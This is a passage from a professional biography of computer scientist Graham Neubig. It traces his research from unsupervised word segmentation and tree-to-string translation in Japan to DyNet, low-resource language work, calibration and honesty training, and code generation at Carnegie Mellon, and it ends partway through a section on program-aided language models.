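# Graham Neubig: a professional biography, from Kyoto University to Carnegie Mellon and All Hands AI

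## Kyoto and Nara: doctoral student and assistant professor in Japan (to 2016)

Graham Neubig is a computer scientist who works on language technology. He is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh. He is also chief scientist of All Hands AI, which he co-founded in 2024 to develop OpenHands, an open-source program that writes and repairs software. His research career began in Japan, where he earned his doctorate and held his first academic post.

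A few terms recur in his work. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that develops programs to read, translate and produce human language. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words or smaller units, so it can predict what comes next. A large language model (LLM) is a language model built from a very large neural network and trained on very large amounts of text and code. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, taking an action such as running a command or clicking on a page, receiving the result, and picking the next action. A parallel corpus is a collection of sentences paired with their translations, from which translation systems learn. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Neubig's work in Japan centered on parallel corpora and older, far smaller language models, as LLMs and agents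 came late in his career.

According to ExpertFile's profile *Graham Neubig*, he received a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2005, then a master's (2010) and a doctorate (2012) in informatics from Kyoto University. Kyoto University's published examiners' report on his thesis, *Unsupervised Learning of Lexical Information for Language Processing Systems*, records that he took an oral examination on 22 February 2012 and passed. Some web profiles incorrectly name other universities for the doctorate.

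### What counts as a word

Speech recognisers and translation systems of the time used the word as their basic unit. English text separates words with spaces, but Japanese text doesn't, so a program has to decide where to divide it. The string 東京都 means "Tokyo Metropolis" if divided into 東京 (Tokyo) and 都 (metropolis), but something like "east Kyoto" if divided into 東 and 京都. Speech has no reliable gaps between words either, and languages such as Finnish add so many endings to a stem that a given word may appear only once in a corpus.

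Neubig proposed choosing a system's units based on the data, using long units where there is enough evidence for them and shorter ones where there is not. Because the method needs no hand-annotated text, it might also work for languages that have no dictionary or analyser.

Neubig needed units longer than single letters but shorter than whole sentences. Storing every training sentence as one "word" fits the data perfectly but is useless on new text, while storing single letters leaves no unknown units but captures very little about what follows what. He therefore needed a model that gives new units low probability and repeated ones higher probability. He took it from Teh, who in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes* (2006) had built a language model on a random process with this property.

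An n-gram language model predicts a word w from its context h, usually the one or two words before it. Counting alone fails here, since most possible sequences never occur in the training text and would get a probability of zero. Teh's formula therefore mixes the count with the prediction from a shorter context:

P(w|h) = (c(w,h) − d·t(w,h)) / (θ + c(h)) + ((θ + d·t(h)) / (θ + c(h))) · P(w|h′)

Here c(w,h) is the number of times w has followed h, c(h) is the number of times any word has followed h, and h′ is h without its earliest word. The discount d, which is at least 0 and less than 1, slightly reduces the counts. The strength θ helps to set how much weight the shorter context gets. Statisticians explain t by picturing a "Chinese restaurant", where each occurrence of a word after h is a customer who either joins a table where the same word already sits or opens a new one. Each new table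 requires a fresh draw from the shorter context. The number of tables for w is t(w,h), and the number in the whole restaurant is t(h). Customers are more likely to join fuller tables, which is why units that have proved useful get used again.

Suppose the word w has followed the context h three times out of ten, with one table for w and four in all. Let d be 0.5 and θ be 1, and let the shorter context give w a probability of 0.01. The count then contributes (3 − 0.5)/11, or about 0.227, and the shorter context contributes (1 + 2)/11 × 0.01, or about 0.003. The total is 0.23, compared with 0.30 from plain counting. The difference goes to words that have not yet followed h. If the shorter context also gives one of these words a probability of 0.01, that word gets about 0.003 instead of zero.

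In Teh's model, the chain of ever shorter contexts ends in a fixed vocabulary where every word is equally likely. This does not work when the vocabulary itself has to be learned. Neubig adopted a solution from Daichi Mochihashi and colleagues, who put a second Pitman-Yor model at the end of the chain to spell words out character by character, so that any string can be a word. A long string is improbable at first, but once it has entered the vocabulary, the model gives further uses of it a much higher probability.

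The formula requires word counts, but the word boundaries are still unknown. Gibbs sampling solves this by starting from a rough segmentation of the whole corpus and revising it one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the program removes the sentence's words from the counts, recomputes the probabilities from the rest of the corpus, draws a new segmentation at random according to those probabilities, and adds the new words to the counts. After enough rounds, it draws each segmentation roughly as often as the model and the data together make it probable.

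Neubig, Mimura and colleagues, in *Learning a Language Model from Continuous Speech* (2010), illustrate the drawing step with the phrase "i am ok" written without spaces. Its five letters allow sixteen segmentations, and a real sentence allows far too many to list. So the program works from left to right and stores, for each position, the total probability of all the ways to reach it. The position after the first letter gets P(i). The position after the second gets P(ia) plus P(a) times the value just stored, because "ia" could be one word or two. At the end of the string, the program draws the last word, giving "k" a weight of P(k) times the value stored after four letters, "ok" a weight of P(ok) times the value stored after three, and so on. It then draws the word before that in the same way, and continues until it reaches the start.

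### Learning from speech

In the 2010 paper, Neubig and his colleagues applied the method to recordings, with no text. A recogniser's acoustic model turned each utterance into a lattice, a network of possible sounds, each with a score. They kept the whole lattice because the single best guess is often wrong, and used the sampler to choose the sounds and the word boundaries together. The recordings came from meetings of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The training sets ranged from 7.9 to 116.7 minutes of speech, and another 27.2 minutes served as the test set.

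With no language model, the recogniser got 34.20% of the phonemes (the distinct sounds of the language) wrong. The learned models lowered this by at least 7 percentage points, even with only 7.9 minutes of training speech. No language model could have brought the error below 8.10%, because the right sounds were sometimes missing from the lattice. Using the two preceding words as context gave a vocabulary of 708 items, compared with 4,480 for a model without context, which tended to join whole phrases together.

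A language model trained on human transcripts of the same speech still did better. More seriously, as Neubig and colleagues acknowledge, the system discovered words using an acoustic model that had already been trained on the sounds of Japanese. For a language with no written resources, building such a model is a large part of the work. The system was also slow, taking about three seconds to draw one sample of a three-second utterance.

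### From words to phrases, and down to characters

From 2010 to 2012 Neubig was also an intern with Taro Watanabe at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, where he applied the same idea to translation. Statistical machine translation, the standard method before neural networks, used rules and probabilities that a program derived from counts in a parallel corpus. In phrase-based systems, the rules made up a phrase table, a list of word sequences with their translations and scores. Usually, a program called GIZA++ first linked individual words across each sentence pair, and another routine then collected every sequence compatible with those links.

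Neubig, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *An Unsupervised Model for Joint Phrase Alignment and Extraction*, replaced both steps with one model. The model generates a whole sentence pair as a single stored phrase if that is probable enough. Otherwise, it splits the pair in two, keeps the halves in the same order or swaps them in one language, and repeats the process on each half. It adds every phrase it generates at each stage, long or short, to the Pitman-Yor memory, so the memory can serve as the phrase table.

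They tested it on translation from four languages into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| From | BLEU, standard method | BLEU, new model | Phrases, standard method | Phrases, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.62 | 16.58 | 4.91 million | 1.02 million |
| Spanish | 22.00 | 21.79 | 4.30 million | 0.86 million |
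| French | 21.35 | 21.50 | 4.01 million | 0.75 million |
| Japanese | 23.20 | 23.23 | 4.22 million | 0.72 million |

Accuracy is about equal, and the tables are roughly a fifth of the size. The Kyoto examiners put the figure at 20% or less, though the German table is slightly over that. Storing phrases of every length was essential. A version that stored only the smallest phrases fell to 17.97 on French.

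A model that can choose its own phrases does not have to start from words. *Machine Translation without Words through Substring Alignment* (2012), by Neubig, Watanabe and colleagues, applied the model to plain characters. Earlier character-based attempts had worked only for closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, because a single letter gives almost no information about its translation. The new system aligned strings of any length. It counted which strings tended to occur in the same sentence pairs across the corpus, so that the search began with plausible matches. It also made a quick estimate of how well the rest of the sentence could still be aligned, which let it discard bad alignments early and nearly doubled its speed on Finnish.

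The character system scored 18.38 BLEU from Finnish into English, compared with 20.41 for the standard word system and 6.91 for the older way of aligning characters. When BLEU was computed over characters instead of words, the new system scored higher than the standard one, 62.44 to 60.01. It often got a word right except for a letter or two, which counts as a complete miss in word-level BLEU. Two human raters, who scored 100 sentences each from 0 to 5, found no significant difference between character and word translation for Finnish (2.83 against 2.85) or for Japanese (2.15 against 2.09).

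The character system was better at translating words it had not seen in training. For example, it translated the Finnish compound *tasa-arvodirektiivi* as "equality directive", while the word system copied it into the English unchanged. Word-based translation remained better at word order and at choosing between common words, and it was still clearly ahead on French. The training sentences had at most 100 characters and the raters saw only short ones, so the results support translating without words only for short sentences.

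Some of the Kyoto work did use annotation. KyTea, a text analyser that splits Japanese into words, learns from examples that people have segmented by hand. Neubig, Nakata and Mori (2011) describe the approach in *Pointwise Prediction for Robust, Adaptable Japanese Morphological Analysis*. "Pointwise" means that the program predicts whether there is a word boundary at each gap between two characters without using its predictions for the other gaps. The phrase 宝石を磨く ("polish a gem") has four gaps, with no boundary inside 宝石 ("gem") and a boundary at each of the other three. Neubig used KyTea to prepare the human transcripts for comparison in the speech experiment, and later the Japanese text for his translation systems at Nara.

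### Assistant professor at Nara

Neubig moved to the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2012 and left for Carnegie Mellon in 2016. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists him in its database of Japanese research grants, under *Neubig Graham*, as an assistant professor at Nara from 2012 to 2017 and a visiting associate professor in 2016 and 2018. These posts presumably overlap because NII takes them from the records of individual grants.

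He led two grants, one on the reasons behind a translation system's choices (2013 to 2015) and one on controllable text generation with neural networks (2016 to 2018). He was also a member of several larger projects. The closest to his own interests was Satoshi Nakamura's grant for simultaneous speech translation of news and lectures (2012 to 2016). A simultaneous system cannot wait for the speaker to finish, so it has to divide the speech into pieces. Shorter pieces reduce the delay but leave less context to translate from. Yusuke Oda, Neubig, Nakamura and others published a method for choosing where to divide the speech in 2014, and a later paper from the group was about preserving a speaker's emphasis on particular words in translation. NII also lists papers from these years on less closely related topics, including artificial voices for people who speak with an electrolarynx and software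 that trains social skills.

Neubig's first grant, worth 3.1 million yen in direct costs, addressed a problem he saw in statistical translation. His final report, *Automatic Prediction of Reasons for Translation, and Use within Machine Translation Systems* (2016), describes a system that translates a Japanese sentence perfectly but produces nonsense when か (*ka*) is added, even though the meaning stays the same. The verb in the sentence, *agemashita*, can mean "gave" or "raised". A human translator knows that a watch is something one gives. The system had stored only chunks such as "gave a gift" and "raised a curtain", so without a chunk for a watch it had no basis for choosing between the two meanings. Neubig wanted systems with fewer rules and better reasons for them, and he looked for those reasons in grammar.

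His main method was tree-to-string translation. In Japanese, "I bought a pen" is 私はペンを買った (*watashi wa pen o katta*), word for word "I, pen, bought" with two particles. To translate the sentence, the system first uses a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to turn the English into a tree with a subject, "I", and a verb phrase containing the verb "bought" and the noun phrase "a pen". It then translates the tree piece by piece, using rules it has extracted from a parallel corpus. One rule, which contains no English words, turns a verb followed by its object into the object, the particle *o* and the verb. Other rules fill the slots, so that "bought" becomes *katta* and "a pen" becomes *pen*, without the article, which Japanese lacks. A rule for the whole sentence puts the particle *wa* after the subject. The verb must move to the end however long the object is, and a grammatical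 rule handles this more easily than a list of memorised word sequences.

Neubig (2013) released Travatar, an open-source program for this kind of translation. Its rules preserve the tree's inner structure, which shows, for example, who has the telescope in "I saw a girl with a telescope". Since parsers often get this wrong, Travatar can also take a "forest", a compact store of many possible trees, and choose among them while it translates. On English-to-Japanese translation of Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, it scored 23.15 BLEU with single trees and 23.97 with forests, against 22.27 for Moses, the standard phrase-based software. Moses's own tree-to-string mode scored 23.81 but needed more than five times as many rules. By Neubig's count, about ten organisations were using Travatar by 2016.

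Some other research groups had found translation from trees far better than phrase-based translation, while others had found it worse. Neubig and Duh (2014), in *On the Elements of an Accurate Tree-to-String Machine Translation System*, suspected that the parts around the translation model caused the disagreement, and varied them on about three million sentence pairs from patents. With a poor choice of parts, their English-to-Japanese system scored 36.23 BLEU, barely above the 35.84 of a phrase-based system. With a good choice, it scored 40.84. The same changes raised the Japanese-to-English score from 31.15 to 33.70. The other groups that had found little benefit from trees may well have tested only systems with poorly chosen parts.

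Parsing made the largest difference in translation into Japanese. A better parser raised the score from 38.95 to 39.26, and using forests instead of single trees raised it to 40.84. Word alignment made the next largest difference. Replacing GIZA++ with Nile, an aligner that learns from hand-aligned examples, added 1.3 points, but did almost nothing for the phrase-based system. Neubig and Duh explain that in the syntax-based system, one false link across a phrase boundary produces a bad rule and also blocks the extraction of several good ones. With GIZA++'s alignments, that system even learned that English verbs and objects should mostly stay in their English order. As few as 68 hand-aligned sentences gave nearly the whole gain into Japanese. The search procedure, which decides which partial translations to pursue, mattered most when the program had time to examine only a few of them.

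At the 2014 Workshop on Asian Translation, Neubig entered a Travatar system that used the settings from the paper with Duh, plus dictionaries and a neural language model. His slides, *NAIST at WAT 2014*, show it in first place by 1.8 to 3.6 BLEU in all four tasks, which covered Japanese-English and Japanese-Chinese translation in both directions. In 2015, the group also used statistical translation to turn program code into pseudo-code that a beginner could read. Neubig co-wrote a Japanese textbook on NLP in 2016.

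By then neural networks had begun to change the field, and Neubig was using them in his own systems. Travatar produced a list of candidate translations, and a recurrent neural network, which can keep track of words far apart in a sentence, rescored them. Neubig checked the changes by hand and found that phrase order had improved in 26 cases and worsened in 4, while auxiliary verbs had improved in 15 and worsened in none. He had been building trees to handle these long-distance relations, but the network handled them without a grammar.

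## Carnegie Mellon from 2016: translation, research tools and open courses

Neubig joined Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute as an assistant professor in the summer or autumn of 2016. He still gave Nara as his employer in his grant report of 10 June, but was at Carnegie Mellon when the translation news site Slator covered his paper of 3 October. That paper applied neural networks to simultaneous translation, which he had worked on in Japan. He was promoted to associate professor between November 2019 and June 2021. The New York Times quoted him as an assistant professor at the start of that period, in a quotation on his ExpertFile page, and Aupperlee (2021) used the new title at the end of it, in the university news article *Neubig Named Finalist for Blavatnik National Awards for Young Scientists*. His research group, NeuLab, works mainly on question answering, code generation,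 multilingual processing, and evaluation and interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their output).

### Neural translation and rare words

In neural machine translation, a single network learns from a parallel corpus to translate sentences itself instead of rescoring another system's output.

A system with a phrase table can reuse a translation it has seen only once. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so what the network learns about "dog" also helps it with "cat". But it can also confuse rare words of the same kind. *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) gives the example of a system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway". A question about extramarital affairs became one about soccer.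 Both translations are fluent, so a reader who knew no English would have no reason to doubt them.

Their remedy was to add a dictionary of translation probabilities. The network already had an attention mechanism, which gives each source word a weight whenever the network is about to produce a target word. The weights add up to 1. If the source word f_j has the weight a_j, the dictionary's probability for a target word e is

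p_dict(e) = Σ_j a_j · p(e|f_j)

Arthur and his co-authors added log(p_dict(e) + ε), with ε set to 0.001, to the network's score for e before converting the scores into probabilities. Because that conversion uses exponentials, the addition multiplies the network's own probability by p_dict(e) + ε, and the results are then rescaled.

Suppose the network gives the Japanese word for Norway a probability of 0.50 and the word for Tunisia 0.05. Suppose also that "Tunisia" in the source has an attention weight of 0.8, and that the dictionary gives its correct translation a probability of 0.9. The factor is then about 0.72 for the correct word and 0.001 for the wrong one, so the correct word becomes about 72 times as probable as the wrong one. The constant ε lets the model still choose words that are missing from the dictionary.

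The team built the main dictionary by running the word aligner GIZA++ on the same training sentences. A hybrid version also used Eijiro, a hand-made English-Japanese dictionary, for words that GIZA++ had missed. They tested both dictionaries on travel conversations and on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, and counted how many of the rare words in the human translations each system produced.

| System | BLEU, travel | BLEU, Kyoto | Rare words, travel | Rare words, Kyoto |
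|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 48.18 | 22.62 | 27% | 14% |
| Neural | 48.31 | 20.86 | 17% | 18% |
| Neural, learned dictionary | 49.74 | 23.20 | 50% | 19% |
| Neural, hybrid dictionary | 50.34 | 22.80 | 42% | 17% |

The better dictionary for each test set added 2.0 to 2.3 BLEU. On the Kyoto articles, this moved the neural system from below the phrase-based one to above it. The rare-word gain was large only on the travel conversations, where the test set had 508 sentences, so those percentages are probably based on few words. A hierarchical statistical system that Arthur and colleagues built with Travatar still had the highest score on the travel conversations, 52.27.

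In *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Neubig (2016) describes his entry to that year's Workshop on Asian Translation, which again used such dictionaries. He also trained the network to raise its BLEU score directly. The system came first in Japanese-to-English translation, a task he had won two years earlier with Travatar.

### DyNet and teaching materials

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, which requires the derivative of the error with respect to each parameter. Toolkits calculate these derivatives automatically using a computation graph, a record of every operation and of which results feed into which. Neubig was the main developer of one such toolkit, DyNet, according to an undated biography at NEXT Canada. In *DyNet*, Neubig, Dyer and colleagues (2017) explain how it differs from the most popular toolkits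 of the time.

In TensorFlow and Theano at the time, the programmer defined the graph once, and the toolkit then ran every example through it. This works well for images that are all 64 by 64 pixels. The toolkit can spend a long time optimising the graph because it will reuse it many thousands of times, and it can plan how to spread the work over several machines.

Sentences are harder to fit into a fixed graph. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, so the number of steps depends on the length of the sentence. Networks that follow a parse tree need a different order of computation for every sentence. The fixed-graph toolkits could handle this only through special loop operations inside the graph, which looked nothing like loops in ordinary code. Programs often crashed far from the line that contained the mistake.

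DyNet builds a new graph for each sentence while the program runs. The programmer writes an ordinary loop over the words in Python or C++, and each pass through the loop adds one step to the graph. After the last word, DyNet computes the error, works backwards through the graph to get the derivatives, and updates the parameters. It discards the graph but keeps the parameters for the next sentence. The program can also choose its next step based on a value it has just computed, as a parser may need to.

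DyNet has to build a graph for every training example, which can slow training. Neubig and colleagues limited the delay with a fast C++ core and a simple graph format. The format could be simple because loops and conditions stayed in the programmer's own code. In their tests, DyNet was at least as fast as the fixed-graph toolkits and much faster than Chainer, another toolkit that built its graphs as the program ran. Arthur and colleagues had used Chainer for the dictionary experiments.

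DyNet is open source, and much of Neubig's teaching material is also freely available. At Carnegie Mellon he has taught courses on neural networks for NLP, advanced NLP and multilingual NLP. According to his biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, he publishes advanced course materials and video lectures on his website. In 2017, a year after the Japanese textbook, he released a written tutorial on neural machine translation for readers who know basic mathematics and programming but have no experience with neural networks.

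### Languages with little data

The methods so far all depend on large parallel corpora or many annotated examples, and low-resource languages have little of either. One way to help is to create the data. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) did this for named entity recognition, the task of finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Neubig was one of the paper's 61 authors.

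The datasets covered Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yorùbá. The sentences came from local news, so that they would contain names that matter to speakers. Native speakers from the same regions annotated them as volunteers through Masakhane, a community of researchers in African NLP, and all became authors. The annotators met in workshops to settle disagreements, which helps explain why their agreement was almost perfect. The datasets are small, from 921 sentences for Luo to 3,190 for Igbo.

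Adelani and colleagues scored systems by F1, which combines the share of names a system finds with the share of its answers that are right, on a scale of 0 to 100. A DyNet network trained from scratch averaged 69.2. XLM-R, a language model that other researchers had trained on text in 100 languages, averaged 79.0 after further training on the new data. Training XLM-R on extra unannotated text in each language beforehand raised the average to 82.6. Another multilingual model, mBERT, scored 0 on Amharic because its training text contained no Amharic script.

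The team also trained XLM-R on one language and tested it on others. It averaged 37.2 on six of the African languages after training on about 14,000 English sentences, but 53.1 after training on only about 1,900 sentences in Hausa, a nearby language.

An average score gives little idea of where a system fails. Neubig has worked on software that shows this, including ExplainaBoard, which divides test results by properties of the items, such as their length. Adelani and colleagues analyzed their own systems in this way. Leaving out Amharic, mBERT and XLM-R had nearly equal average scores, at 79.5 and 79.2. On names of four or more words, however, mBERT fell to 59.1 and XLM-R only to 63.2. On names that had not appeared in the training data, both fell by about five points. Long names were the main weakness of both models, but the averages alone would not have shown this or given a researcher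 a reason to choose between them. According to *HausaNLP* (2025), a second version of MasakhaNER has since brought the number of languages to 20.

Ten languages are a small part of the world's 6,500 or so. To measure the wider gap, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, gave each language a utility u for each task. This is the score of the best published system they found, divided by the best score possible, or by the best score in any language where no maximum exists. A language with no published results gets 0. They then averaged over languages, weighting each by its number of speakers n raised to a power τ:

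M_τ = Σ_l d_l · u_l, where d_l = n_l^τ / Σ_k n_k^τ

The average weights all speakers equally when τ = 1 and all languages equally when τ = 0. In a world with two languages, one with 90 million speakers and a utility of 0.8 and the other with 10 million speakers and a utility of 0.2, the average is 0.74 at τ = 1, 0.65 at τ = 0.5 and 0.50 at τ = 0.

Most of the tasks scored much better when languages were weighted by their number of speakers than when all languages counted equally. Published results for speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, but for most of these the quality was about half that of the best English system. Tests existed in only 17 languages for question answering, and in 15 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The choice of τ also changes which languages deserve attention next. Weighting by speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already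 have good systems. Counting languages equally favours small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sami, and a compromise between the two favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yorùbá.

Blasi and colleagues also asked why some languages get so much more research than others. The approximate GDP of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did, though GDP and speaker numbers are closely related. Papers that dealt with more languages did not attract more citations, so researchers had little academic incentive to broaden their work. The study counted papers from major international conferences, so it missed commercial systems and work presented only at national meetings, and the real coverage may be somewhat better than it reported.

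In June 2021 the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the New York Academy of Sciences named Neubig a finalist for their National Awards for Young Scientists, citing his work towards language technology for everyone. He was one of 31 finalists chosen from 298 nominations, and the first from Carnegie Mellon. "I want to allow people to speak to computers in their own language," he told Aupperlee. His biographies also include the goal of letting people communicate with each other in their own languages.

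### Confidence and declining to answer

Around 2020, researchers were finding that language models could answer factual questions from what they had learned in training, but users need to know when to trust those answers. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), which Neubig co-authored, studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

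They used questions with a set of candidate answers. A model's confidence in a candidate was the probability it gave to that answer, divided by the total for all the candidates. They sorted the candidates into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. If a model gives 100 candidates a confidence of about 0.9 and only 60 are right, the gap for that band is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of candidates in each band:

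ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The models were badly calibrated, and most of their confidence values were close to 0 or 1. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one model assigned a confidence of 1.00 to "respiration" and 0.00 to the correct answer, "photosynthesis".

Jiang and colleagues tried several corrections on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. One was further training that pushed the score of the right answer above the others by a set margin. Another, temperature scaling, divided the scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, without changing the model. With a temperature of 2, confidences of 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.91 and 0.09. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. They also added up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each answer, because wording strongly affected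 the model's probabilities. In one case, it gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94. Finally, they added a relevant passage from Wikipedia to the question.

| Version of UnifiedQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| Margin training | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| Margin training and temperature | 0.769 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
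| Margin training and paraphrases | 0.767 | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| Margin training and Wikipedia | 0.744 | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| All four | 0.748 | 0.044 | 0.079 |

Combining all the corrections gave the lowest error on the main questions but reduced accuracy by two points. Margin training with a temperature did nearly as well on the main questions and slightly better on the harder ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. The corrections helped much less when the model had to pick its answer out of a passage, reducing the error from 0.114 to 0.103 at best.

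These results describe the models of 2020. A version of UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters was already better calibrated than the smaller one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that later models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that calibration improved with size in almost all cases.

A confidence value leaves the user to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. In *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), Yang, Chern and colleagues, again including Neubig, instead trained a model to decline questions when it lacked the answer. They could not inspect the model's knowledge directly, so they inferred it from its answers. They put each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times to LLaMA2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. In the simplest version of the method, a question counted as known if at least one of the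 ten answers was right. They trained the model on its own correct answers to the known questions and on an apology for being unable to answer the rest.

A more detailed version, called Multisample, used all ten attempts. If nine were right and one was wrong, the training data contained nine correct answers and one apology, so the model could learn degrees of certainty.

A model that declines every question never makes anything up, so Yang and colleagues measured both prudence and over-conservativeness. Prudence is the percentage of questions the trained model declines out of those that neither it nor the original model answers correctly. Over-conservativeness is the percentage it declines out of those the original model answered correctly. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness. A model that never declines scores 50, as the original did.

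Multisample scored 75.9. It declined 68% of the questions it should have declined, but also 16% of those the original model had answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. A version that stated its confidence in words before answering scored 74.1 and kept accuracy at 73.3%, which looks like the better trade-off for most uses. When the original model was only told that it could decline, it scored 60.6 and its accuracy fell to 64.7%.

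The training carried over unevenly to other questions. Multisample declined to answer 86% of 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have seen, while the original declined none. But on another set of general questions, Multisample declined 24% of those the original had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the correct answer to every question, whether or not the original could answer it. Its accuracy fell to 87.7% on questions the original had always got right, perhaps because the training had taught it to guess.

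Later papers report weaker results from training on examples of this kind. In *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), such training often generalised poorly. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) uses logical problems instead of trivia, including some that have no answer. Training on examples did not give a reliable signal for these problems, and a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, broke down when every attempt failed. Adding a correct solution to the attempts, so that the model always had one success to learn from, made the training stable and improved the results.

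## From generating code to agents that use the web (2015 to early 2024)

Neubig began his work on programs at Nara, where his group treated code as another language to translate. Students led most of the papers that followed at Carnegie Mellon, and Neubig is usually listed last, the customary place for the senior researcher.

### Programs as a language to translate

Pseudo-code describes each line of a program in ordinary language. Textbooks use it to help beginners, but real programs rarely include it, because programmers who know the language don't need it. In *Learning to Generate Pseudo-code from Source Code using Statistical Machine Translation*, Oda, Fudaba and colleagues (2015) generated pseudo-code automatically. Given the Python line `if x % 5 == 0:`, where `%` gives the remainder after division, the system should write "if x is divisible by 5". Yusuke Oda led the work, and Neubig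 was the third of seven authors.

To translate this line, a phrase-based system has to pair `% 5` with "by 5" and `== 0:` with "is divisible", then swap the two, although `== 0:` has nothing to do with divisibility in most programs. Tree-to-string translation, Neubig's main method at Nara, can store a single rule that turns "X % Y == 0" into "X is divisible by Y". It also suits code better than English, because Python's own parser gives each line exactly one tree, so there are no parsing errors to affect the translation. The translation software aligns words using the tree's leaves, but these omit words such as `if`. Oda and his co-authors added these words back, then used 20 hand-written rules to remove leaves that had no counterpart in the pseudo-code.

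For training data, they hired an engineer to describe 18,805 lines of Django, a framework for building websites, in English. A smaller Japanese set covered 722 lines of solutions to arithmetic puzzles. In English, the best tree-based system scored 54.08 BLEU, and the phrase-based system scored 25.71. In Japanese, five expert programmers gave the tree-based system's output an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the phrase-based system's.

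The group also tested whether the pseudo-code helped people. Fourteen students read Python functions and rated their understanding from 0 to 5. The average was 1.95 for code alone, 2.28 with automatic pseudo-code and 2.60 with pseudo-code written by a person. But the students took 29% longer with the automatic version than with code alone. Oda and colleagues attribute this to a few strange lines that confused readers. That seems plausible, because the human-written version added just as much text and did not slow the students down.

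### From a description to a program

At Carnegie Mellon, Neubig and his student Pengcheng Yin used the same Django data in the reverse direction, to generate the code from the English, in *A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation* (2017). An ordinary neural translation system can write code one symbol at a time, but it may leave a bracket open or put a keyword where Python does not allow one. Yin and Neubig's network instead built a syntax tree, which a standard tool then converted into code.

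The network has two kinds of action. It can apply a grammar rule, which expands the next open slot in the tree, or it can fill a slot with a name or value. At each slot, it can choose only among the rules that Python's grammar permits there, so the finished program is always well formed. For the request "sort my_list in descending order", the correct output is `sorted(my_list, reverse=True)`, and the main steps are:

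1. Apply the rule for a function call, which opens slots for the function, its ordinary arguments and its keyword arguments.
2. Fill the function slot with `sorted`.
3. Open one ordinary argument and fill it with `my_list`.
4. Open one keyword argument, with `reverse` as its name and `True` as its value.

The probability of the program is the product of the probabilities of all the actions. Step 3 needs something extra, because a programmer can call a list anything and the name may never have occurred in training. The network can therefore copy a word v from the request instead of generating it from its vocabulary:

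p(v) = p(gen) · p(v|gen) + p(copy) · p(v|copy)

If `my_list` is missing from the vocabulary, the first term is zero. But if the probability of copying is 0.9 and the probability of choosing `my_list` among the words of the request is 0.8, the name still gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Yin and Neubig tested the system on Django and on Python classes that implement cards from the game Hearthstone. The scores are the percentages of programs that matched the reference exactly.

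| System | Hearthstone | Django |
|---|---|---|
| Neural translation | 1.5 | 45.1 |
| Best earlier code generator | 4.5 | 62.3 |
| Yin and Neubig | 16.2 | 71.6 |

The translation system in the first row was Neubig's own software. The Hearthstone test had only 66 cards, so 16.2% is about eleven cards. Without copying, the Django score fell to 32.3%. Exact matching can reject a correct program that is written differently, but this explained only about 2% of the failures that Yin and Neubig checked by hand. Most of the failed programs were grammatical but wrong. For instance, when asked for a function that tests whether n differs from 1, the model generated one that returns the length of n.

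Both projects depended on descriptions that someone had been paid to write. The programming forum Stack Overflow has many real questions with code in the answers, but much of that code does not answer the question by itself. *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (2018), again with Yin as first author, trained a program on a small number of annotated examples to find the code that matched each question. The program used the structure of each piece of code and how well it corresponded to the question. It found more pairs than earlier methods in Python and Java, with fewer errors. The public dataset from this work, CoNaLa, gave other researchers questions that programmers had asked, for training and testing.

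### Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

By 2022, LLMs could write short programs from a few examples in the prompt, without a built-in grammar. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) used this ability to answer questions that did not mention programming. Luyu Gao, Aman Madaan and Shuyan Zhou contributed equally to the paper, and Neubig was the last author.

The usual method at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples in prose and the model writes out its own reasoning before it answers. In program-aided language models (PAL), the examples contain Python statements and no final answers. The model writes a program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer.

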